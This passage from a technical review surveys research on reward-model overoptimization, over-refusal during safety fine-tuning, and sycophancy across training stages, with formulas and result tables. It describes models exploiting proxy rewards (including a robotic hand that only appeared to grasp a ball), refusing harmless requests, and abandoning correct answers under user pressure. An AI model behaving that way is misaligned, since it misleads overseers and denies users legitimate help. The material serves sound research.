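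This is a divergence between the training and held-out scores, which is weaker evidence than a decline in the held-out score. Regressional error alone would produce a divergence, since the held-out score can keep rising but more slowly than the training score. The test could also miss a problem, because two preference models trained on halves of the same dataset may make the same mistakes.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a later training run, and converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings improved considerably during training, but by less than the preference model predicted. Overoptimization doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because the predictions came from single answers to prepared conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When Bai and colleagues scored those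 conversations with the preference model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. They reported no point at which the crowdworkers' ratings began to fall.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Researchers can check answers to these problems directly, so errors in a gold model can't explain the fall. With a modified selection method designed to be pessimistic about the proxy's scores, accuracy kept improving as samples were added. This fits the idea that the decline comes from answers that the proxy overrates.

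Scores don't decline on every task. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports separate results for datasets where best-of-n overoptimizes and datasets where it doesn't. It uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when quality keeps improving and when it starts to fall. A peak on one set of problems is therefore weak evidence for a peak on another, even with the same selection method.

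### The same shape in DPO and related methods

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found this in summarization experiments using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with a different function of the same quantity.

As KL divergence increased, the models' win rates over the reference summaries rose and then fell for all three methods. This pattern appeared across the final models of runs with different penalties, and also when four intermediate checkpoints from each run were included. The smallest model had low win rates and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. DPO and SLiC produced similar patterns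 on another model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and a fall but don't show which of these two formulas is right. The choice matters for extrapolation because the two curves decline at different rates after the peak.

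Each win rate is also fairly uncertain. Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once and evaluated on 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points. A drop of five points between two checkpoints could easily be noise. The peak recurs across methods, penalties and model sizes, which is much stronger evidence for the general shape than for the turning point of any one run.

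They tested whether length explained the decline, since DPO tends to make answers longer when the training data favor long answers. Correcting for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate. The decline remained and may have become worse, so length can't be the only thing that DPO overoptimizes.

The cause probably differs from the one in RLHF, where the language model generates new answers and the reward model scores them inaccurately. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, and its loss does little to constrain the probabilities of other answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, with each winning once, and none involving the third. The loss is lowest when the first two answers keep their original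 ratio of probabilities, regardless of their total probability, so training can shift nearly all of the probability to the third answer.

They saw this in a small artificial task with a single preference pair. Models trained with each of the three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. The results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many different solutions have the same loss.

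To find the turning point, a developer has to generate answers at each checkpoint and judge them, because the training loss doesn't show where it is. In the summarization experiments, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was strongly related to its win rate.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

If more comparisons allow more optimization, a developer would like to know how much more. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias answer this for an idealized case. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward is at most

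$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms come from separate limits. Even with perfect information about the gold reward, a model that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In the reweighting model of RLHF, this is exactly the gain from optimizing a normally distributed reward. The other limit comes from the preference data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The model has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

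The bound suggests stopping near $K = \log(2pM)$. If every answer suited every prompt ($p = 1$), the stopping point with 100,000 comparisons would be about 12 nats, with a gain of at most 4.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats and raise the maximum gain by 9%, to 5.4 standard deviations. If only one answer in a thousand suited the prompt ($p = 0.001$), the stopping point with 100,000 comparisons would be about 5 nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and the best stopping point also depends on the optimization method, so the formula is more useful for estimating the benefit of extra data than for choosing when to stop.

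For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound rises with $K$ and then becomes flat. It never falls, because $K$ is an upper limit on the distance. A limit of 50 nats still allows a move of 12, so raising the limit can't reduce the best achievable gain.

A more informative reason for the missing decline is the proxy that the proof uses to show that the bound is nearly achievable. This proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and an answer that appears in no comparison gets an average score. Any model's average proxy reward therefore equals its expected gold reward, so optimization can't raise one while lowering the other. Real reward models have no such guarantee, because they can score an unfamiliar answer far above average.

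Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained ten versions of each proxy, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each version, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any number of samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these maximum gains, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%.

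A straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, however, and for the smallest proxy its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of the square root. With noisy labels, the line fitted that proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons are therefore better established than the exact formula.

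These results don't establish that scores rise and then fall with more optimization. Aouad and colleagues analyze only the height of each curve's highest measured point, not what happens after it. Every curve has such a point, whether it later falls, levels off or is still rising at 8,192 samples. Their evidence concerns how much good a given number of comparisons can do. The evidence that further optimization does harm is in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

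### Gold scores and safety

Gao and colleagues measured both a rise and a fall within one procedure, and found the same pattern with proxies of many sizes and two optimization methods. Their result is the strongest case so far by the standard for an established peak. However, the peak is in a reward model's score, which is an imperfect guide to safety.

In one of their examples, they asked the language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. With 10 samples, the selected answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the score for a sponge, the riddle's usual answer. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can fall and then rise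 again, as it did here.

Even a gold model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would inherit the raters' mistakes. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They describe this gap between labels and intentions as a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiment can't detect. If training makes a model better at persuading raters of false claims, a gold score based on those raters' choices could keep rising.

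The proxy and the gold model may also make the same errors. Both used the GPT-3 architecture in this experiment, and Gao and colleagues note that correlation between reward models could make the synthetic setting unrepresentative. If both models overrate the same outputs, optimizing toward those outputs raises both scores, so the gold score may start to fall later than a score based on careful human judgment would, or may not fall at all.

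A decline in the gold score doesn't show what got worse either. The answers might have become too long, less accurate or more dangerous, and each problem would need a different fix. The score can also improve without every behavior improving, because it can average over behaviors that are at different stages. Bai and colleagues found this when they scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. At one stage of their project, the model's harmlessness score had reached the upper end of the range in the training comparisons, where the preference model had little data, while its helpfulness score was still well within the range. They concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness in the same run. Many of the models from that period recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

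## Refusal: early over-refusal and reversals in unsafe answers

The models that recommended therapy to any displeased user had learned a cautious response and used it too widely. Models can overuse refusal in the same way. For example, a language model that learns to refuse requests for help killing a person may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen Python process.

Describing refusal requires both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which should be high, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses (over-refusal), which should be low. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything does perfectly on harmful requests and as badly as possible on harmless ones.

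Many researchers instead report an unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives real help. This differs from 100% minus the refusal rate because some answers neither effectively refuse nor give real help. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, had people check a sample of answers. Of 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 gave harmful help, and the others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

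The two refusal rates can follow different curves because a refusal usually gets a higher reward than the alternatives on a harmful prompt and a lower one on a harmless prompt. If a model could adjust its answers to each prompt separately, as the reweighting formula assumes, training would lower over-refusal from the first step. An early rise in over-refusal therefore needs another explanation. The reward model might score refusals too highly, or the model's other answers might be so poor at first that a refusal scores higher. Most of the evidence, though, concerns shared parameters, which let training on one prompt change the answers to others.

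### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, analyze this spread with a standard approximation for a single small training step. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with target answer $y$, its answers to another prompt $x'$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the model's current error on the training example, and $A$ converts changes in the network's raw output scores into changes in log-probability. $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are by comparing their gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to change each output. When $K$ is large, a step that trains the model to refuse $x$ also trains it to refuse $x'$. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of an answer, because the opening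 largely determines whether the answer is a refusal.

$K$ was estimated for 25 toxic prompts, 25 prompts that only look toxic, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and stayed roughly constant throughout fine-tuning.

A high similarity doesn't by itself explain why refusal wins on harmless prompts when the training data also include look-alikes with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, address this case. For a harmless prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful prompts, with average gradient $\bar g$, changes this margin by about

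$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g,$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for training the model to refuse that harmless prompt or to answer it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the harmful prompts' gradients aligned more closely with $g_{\text{refuse}}$, so training on them pushed harmless look-alikes towards refusal. The harmful prompts' gradients also resembled one another, which lets their effects add up. The look-alikes' gradients were more scattered.

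Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the same idea by using GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts while keeping the harmless parts. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused about 4% of these cleaned prompts. After SFT on harmful prompts paired with refusals and general instructions paired with helpful answers, it refused 71%. When Xue and colleagues reworded the cleaned prompts to be less and less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%. The trained model therefore refuses harmless prompts more often when they resemble the harmful training data.

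### Why over-refusal might later fall

As the model learns to refuse harmful prompts, the error term $G$ shrinks, and so does the push to refuse that spreads to harmless prompts. If the training data also contain helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the error on those examples grows as over-refusal rises. The correction from those examples can eventually outweigh this push, so that over-refusal starts to fall.

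An invented example shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose a model trains on one harmful prompt, with a refusal as the target, and one harmless look-alike, with a helpful answer as the target. It refuses them with probabilities $P_h$ and $P_b$. A step on either prompt moves the log-odds of refusing the other by 80% as much. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_h}{1-P_h} = (1 - P_h) - 0.8\,P_b, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_b}{1-P_b} = 0.8\,(1 - P_h) - P_b.$$

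Both probabilities start at about 5%. The last column of the table shows over-refusal when the training data leave out the look-alike.

| Training time | Refusal of harmful prompt (%) | Refusal of look-alike (%) | Refusal of look-alike, not in training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| 7.5 | 61 | 31 | 59 |
| 20 | 79 | 21 | 82 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 95 |

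Over-refusal peaks at 31%, then takes about fifteen times as long to return to its starting level as it took to peak. It falls even though the similarity between the prompts stays at 80% throughout, so the constant similarity Lu and colleagues measured does not rule out a later fall in over-refusal. Over-refusal never falls if the look-alike is missing from the training data.

The example describes SFT. DPO starts differently because it gives every preference pair the same weight until the model moves from its starting point. Suppose there are equal numbers of harmful and look-alike pairs, each ranking a refusal against a helpful answer. The harmful pairs then push the model towards refusing the look-alike only 80% as strongly as the look-alike pairs push against it. Over-refusal would fall from the first step, and would rise first only if the harmful pairs outnumbered the look-alikes by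 more than 1.25 to 1. So an early peak in over-refusal under SFT does not guarantee one under DPO, even with the same prompts.

Experiments support the importance of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, though they compare finished models and don't measure how refusal changes during training. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with two kinds of harmless data. The model refused 96% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K when trained with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, but 1% when trained with 248 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the matched data lowered refusals from nearly 100% to 59%, still above the 17% before fine-tuning. The matched data also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8%.

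Lu and colleagues had less success adding look-alikes to ordinary SFT. They put 250 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, into the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the share of those same prompts that the model answered rose only from 73% to 75%. They did better with an extra stage before safety training that pushed the model's internal representations of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts apart. The share of OR-Bench prompts that the model answered then rose from 72% to 83%, although it had not trained on any of them, and safety also improved.

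### A question about hurricanes

Lu and colleagues also tracked how likely a model was to refuse each of three prompts during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The model's probability of refusing the ordinary prompt, which asked it to describe what happens when a hurricane forms, reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

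This looks like early over-refusal on a harmless question, but it is weak evidence that over-refusal peaks during preference training. The model was trained with SFT, which involved no preference judgments, and the trace covers one ordinary prompt, one toxic prompt and one seemingly toxic prompt. The model may also never have refused the hurricane question. If it always chooses its most probable answer, a 10% refusal probability can produce no refusals, whereas random sampling would produce about one in ten. Lu and colleagues interpret the probability as a sign of fragility, since a small change in the prompt or the sampling could cause a refusal.

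The measure is approximate. It adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of openings, including "No," which can also begin a helpful answer. The list contains "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts with the same words, so the sum counts some refusals twice.

In a larger test, Lu and colleagues tracked 250 seemingly toxic prompts, 300 toxic prompts and 300 general ones. The average refusal probability rose sharply for all three groups. Observed refusals of both toxic and seemingly toxic prompts also increased as training continued. Across three models, the refusal rate for seemingly toxic prompts ended above 20%. The broader evidence from these experiments shows a rise, although the hurricane trace may hint at a peak.

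### More safety data, and more training on it

In Meta's 2023 technical report on Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, safety scores improved and average helpfulness held steady, but false refusals became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at around 0.05%, and were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The results show no sign of a reversal. The experiment also varied the amount of safety data across separate runs, rather than the length of one run.

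Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models that can handle Arabic, saving checkpoints during training, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. An automatic judge labeled refusals and agreed with human labels 89% of the time in a sample of 300.

When the training data contained only refusals, the models soon began refusing almost everything. Llama 3 8B went from refusing 10% of harmless prompts to 100% within ten steps. After 100 steps, all five models refused at least 93% of harmless prompts, and none had recovered. This pattern matches the last column of the invented example.

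Training on a mix of 70% helpful answers and 30% refusals gave more varied curves. Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order, with the training step in brackets.

| Model | Before | First checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 39.9 / 98.2 (50) | 25.2 / 93.7 (100) | 19.5 / 92.4 (200) |
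| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.2 / 86.5 (50) | 19.5 / 92.0 (150) | 13.1 / 88.3 (300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 35.1 / 96.7 (50) | 42.4 / 97.4 (200) | 37.1 / 96.4 (313) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 24.6 / 93.0 (50) | 36.0 / 95.5 (150) | 35.6 / 96.2 (313) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 26.1 / 95.3 (50) | 39.8 / 97.7 (200) | 32.6 / 96.7 (313) |

Among the three checkpoints, over-refusal is highest at the middle one in every model except ALLaM. When the starting model is included, over-refusal rises and then falls in Llama 3 and Qwen 7B, rises to a plateau in Qwen 3B, and changes direction twice in Fanar. In ALLaM, it doubles by step 50 and returns to within 0.1 points of its starting level by step 200.

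The falls in ALLaM, Fanar, Llama 3 and Qwen 7B are all more than five percentage points. The choice of prompts can't explain falls that large, because it contributes less than one point of uncertainty. Variation between training seeds also appears small. When Zbib and colleagues repeated other mixes with three seeds, the standard deviation in over-refusal was at most 0.6 points. Qwen 3B's fall of 0.4 points is well within noise.

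However, ALLaM's curve is less reliable than it looks. Zbib and colleagues elsewhere report an over-refusal rate of 28.1% for a 70/30 ALLaM model, nearly nine points above the last checkpoint in the table. If that model is the end of the same run, over-refusal rose again after step 200. If it came from another run, the two runs differed by far more than the repeated seeds did. The checkpoint runs used a single seed.

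These declines in over-refusal also differ from the one in the invented example, where the model keeps getting better at refusing harmful prompts as over-refusal declines. In Qwen 7B, between steps 200 and 313, the odds of refusing fell by 27% for harmless prompts and by 32% for harmful ones. Llama 3, Fanar and ALLaM also refused fewer harmful prompts as their over-refusal fell. The models seem to have become less likely to refuse either kind of prompt, without getting better at telling them apart. This may be because the helpful examples came from a general instruction dataset and were not chosen to resemble the harmful prompts.

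### Unsafe answers across the stages of Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 results include preference training, but only as one stage among several. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released 7B models on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two collections of harmful requests. A language model judged whether each answer gave substantive help. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published rates and prompt counts, which reflect only uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

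| Instruct model | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 (34.5–43.6) | 35.4 (32.8–38.2) |
| SFT | 3.0 (1.8–5.0) | 4.8 (3.7–6.2) |
| DPO | 5.3 (3.5–7.8) | 8.9 (7.4–10.7) |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 (2.4–6.2) | 9.8 (8.2–11.6) |

SFT removed most of the unsafe answers on both SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, but the rate of unsafe answers rose after DPO. It then fell partway back on SORRY-Bench but did not fall on AILuminate, so the model was safest on both tests right after SFT.

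The rise at DPO is better supported than the later fall. On AILuminate, the SFT and DPO intervals don't overlap. DPO also raised the unsafe rate in Olmo 3's Think branch, which is trained to reason at length, from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate. In the Instruct branch, the rate rose from 14.2% to 24.9% when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies a different standard.

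The fall in the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench after reinforcement learning amounts to about six of 436 prompts. Latif and colleagues generated one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable token, yet a second run of the same SFT model gave an unsafe rate of 3.9% instead of 3.0%, a difference of about four prompts. The final model's rate is also 3.9%. In the Think branch, reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate on both tests, to 7.6% and 15.3%, so the decrease may be real even though the Instruct result is weak.

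Latif and colleagues report paired intervals for the difference between the final Think and Instruct models. The Think model's rate was higher by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (1.2 to 6.2) and by 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). These intervals compare the two branches and don't test whether the rate reversed direction within either branch.

Even if the reversal were certain, it would not show how unsafe answers change with the amount of training alone, because each stage has its own data and objective. The move from base to SFT also changed the prompt format from plain text completion to a chat template. Training content matters too, as other Olmo 3 models in the same audit show. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model, unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks.

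The result also depends on the test. The developers' safety score for the 7B Instruct models rose slightly at DPO, while Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers. They did not measure over-refusal on these models, so the SFT model's low unsafe rate could partly reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests as well.

### Refusal before and after DPO

Zbib and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal before and after DPO. They trained their selected SFT models for one pass over 20,000 preference pairs, half on harmful prompts and half on harmless ones. For the harmless prompts, the pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal.

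| Model | After SFT: harmless / harmful refused (%) | After DPO: harmless / harmful refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

Both Qwen models became more prone to over-refusal during SFT and less prone during DPO, another reversal between stages. During DPO, Llama 3 kept moving in the same direction as during SFT. The preference data were the same, so the effect of DPO on refusal depended on the model.

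The harmless pairs did little to reduce over-refusal. In another version of the data, Zbib and colleagues replaced them with pairs in which both answers were helpful, so nothing in the harmless half directly discouraged refusal. The median difference in over-refusal between the two versions was 0.4 points. As with the SFT mixes, examples that don't resemble the harmful prompts may do little to prevent over-refusal.

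Results may also vary a great deal between repeated DPO runs. Two Llama 3 models trained on that other version of the data differed only in how Zbib and colleagues had ordered the training file, and the software reshuffled the data anyway. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. Since such similar runs differed by 45 points, a ten-point rise or fall within a single run would be weak evidence about DPO in general.

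*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how well models resisted 20 kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around safety training, before and after DPO or RLHF. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 84.3% of the attacks before further training, 87.8% after RLHF and 98.2% after DPO. The paper's own method, which rewards the model for confident answers and uses no preference judgments, reached 99.1%. The main comparison doesn't separately measure over-refusal, which could increase with resistance.

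None of these preference-training results comes from checkpoints within a DPO or RLHF run, so they can't establish a peak in refusal. The SFT curves for Llama 3 and Qwen 7B are stronger evidence of a peak because they rise and fall by more than the measured noise, but each comes from one run with three checkpoints. Repeating the DPO experiment of Zbib and colleagues would be a natural way to look for a peak during preference training. One pass over 20,000 pairs took about 625 steps, which is short enough to repeat with several seeds and to test every 50 steps on the same harmless and harmful prompts.

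## Sycophancy: what changes during preference training and whether it turns back

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user, or giving in to one, without new evidence. Researchers often attribute it to preference training, because people tend to like answers that agree with them, and training on their judgments should make such answers more common. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did much to popularize this explanation with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which measured sycophancy during reinforcement learning and under best-of-n selection. But Perez and colleagues had found earlier, in 2022, that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

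More recent studies have tested models after each stage of training. Most find some sycophancy before preference training begins, and they find that preference training increases it in some models and reduces it in others.

### What the amplification theory predicts

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. Like any behavior, it changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. To compare an optimized model with its starting point, they take the starting model's answers to a prompt and average $e^{t\,r}$ separately over those that agree with the user and those that don't. Agreement is more common at optimization strength $t$ than at the start exactly when

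$$\mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{t\,r} \mid \text{agrees}\right] > \mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{t\,r} \mid \text{does not agree}\right].$$

When $t$ is small, agreement increases if agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than the others. When $t$ is large, the few highest-reward answers in each group dominate the averages, so the trend can reverse.

The theory predicts that preference training increases sycophancy where the reward model favors agreement with false beliefs and decreases it where the reward model favors correcting them. Optimization can only amplify a bias already in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues trace the direction of the change to the people who compared the answers.

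A behavior changes slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal, so weak optimization should have little effect on a model that almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

Raters' bias towards agreement varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open platform, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries.

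The datasets differed much more on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where a good answer would push back. The margin for these was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A reward model that accurately learned these preferences would favor agreement with such claims if trained on Chatbot Arena and slightly disfavor it if trained on Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training models on them, so this remains a prediction.

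### Opposite changes at the DPO stage

Olmo 3 7B Instruct has the largest measured rise in sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that every model in their study initially answered correctly. After each answer, they objected, using 11 objections of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through the final training stage, reinforcement learning.

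On the same test, Tülu 3 8B, which goes through the same three kinds of training, showed a slight decrease at DPO. Blank and colleagues traced the difference to the models that wrote the preference pairs. For nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is generally more capable, but it gave in to users 22.5 times as often.

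Blank and colleagues then ran DPO on these pairs alone, starting from the SFT model, and the rate of giving way rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the smaller model's answers, it fell to 0.6%. The prompts, answers and algorithm were the same in both runs, which is strong evidence that the content of the preferences determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. The pattern held across 15 DPO models trained on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Sycophancy in Tülu 3 also more than doubled at DPO when Blank and colleagues rewrote its preference pairs with the two Qwen models.

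The preference pairs look harmless. Only 4% have several turns, and a text search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. Both answers comply with the correction in all 11. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the same data for sycophancy. The model flagged under 1% of the examples, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred. Taken at face value, these labels suggest that training would reduce sycophancy.

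The rise in sycophancy must therefore have spread from prompts where the model had no chance to give in to the user, much as refusal spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. This limits how developers can use the amplification theory. To apply the theory, a developer needs to know how agreeing answers are rewarded on the prompts of interest. These preference pairs contain almost no direct evidence of that reward, so inspecting them for rewarded agreement would not have warned a developer of the rise.

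The increase in sycophancy also depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other objectives that learn from both preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

### Tülu 3 falls at DPO, but may not have risen before it

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages at 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished two forms of sycophancy. Deference is moving towards a view the user states, and capitulation is abandoning an earlier answer when the user objects.

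Every base model (a model before any post-training) showed deference. Base models also gave more weight to some sources than others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs in each lineage and dataset, and the released model ranked the pair the same way as its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

Yao and colleagues measured capitulation by responding to a model's correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The Llama 3.1 8B base model, from which Tülu 3 8B is trained, abandoned at most about 20% of its answers, whether its confidence in them was low or high. SFT raised the rate, and DPO then lowered it. In OLMo 2 7B, capitulation instead rose from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to the released model. They left the OLMo 2 base model out of this test because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's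 reply.

Tülu 3's capitulation thus rises and then falls across stages, with its highest point before preference training starts. The fall has support from three studies. Besides Yao and colleagues and Blank and colleagues, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found it with a different test. They evaluated three models after each stage on three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks questions about math and medicine, then challenges correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
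- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, has users describe themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model takes the user's side.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, among other things, and scores answers for habits such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting their assumptions.

All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. The last column describes the pattern across all four stages.

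| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | Fall |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | Fall, then rise |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | Fall, then level |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | Rise, then level |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | Rise |
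| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | Rise |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | Rise, then slight fall |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Rise, then level |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | Rise, then level |

Tülu 3's score on SycEval falls by 5.8 points at DPO, but its base model scores higher than its SFT model, whereas Yao and colleagues found that the base model scored lower. The base model is the hardest to test in conversation because it hasn't been trained for it. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters, while Yang and colleagues judged free-form text after filtering out incoherent replies. The evidence that DPO reduces capitulation in Tülu 3 is therefore fairly good, but whether capitulation rose before DPO depends on the test.

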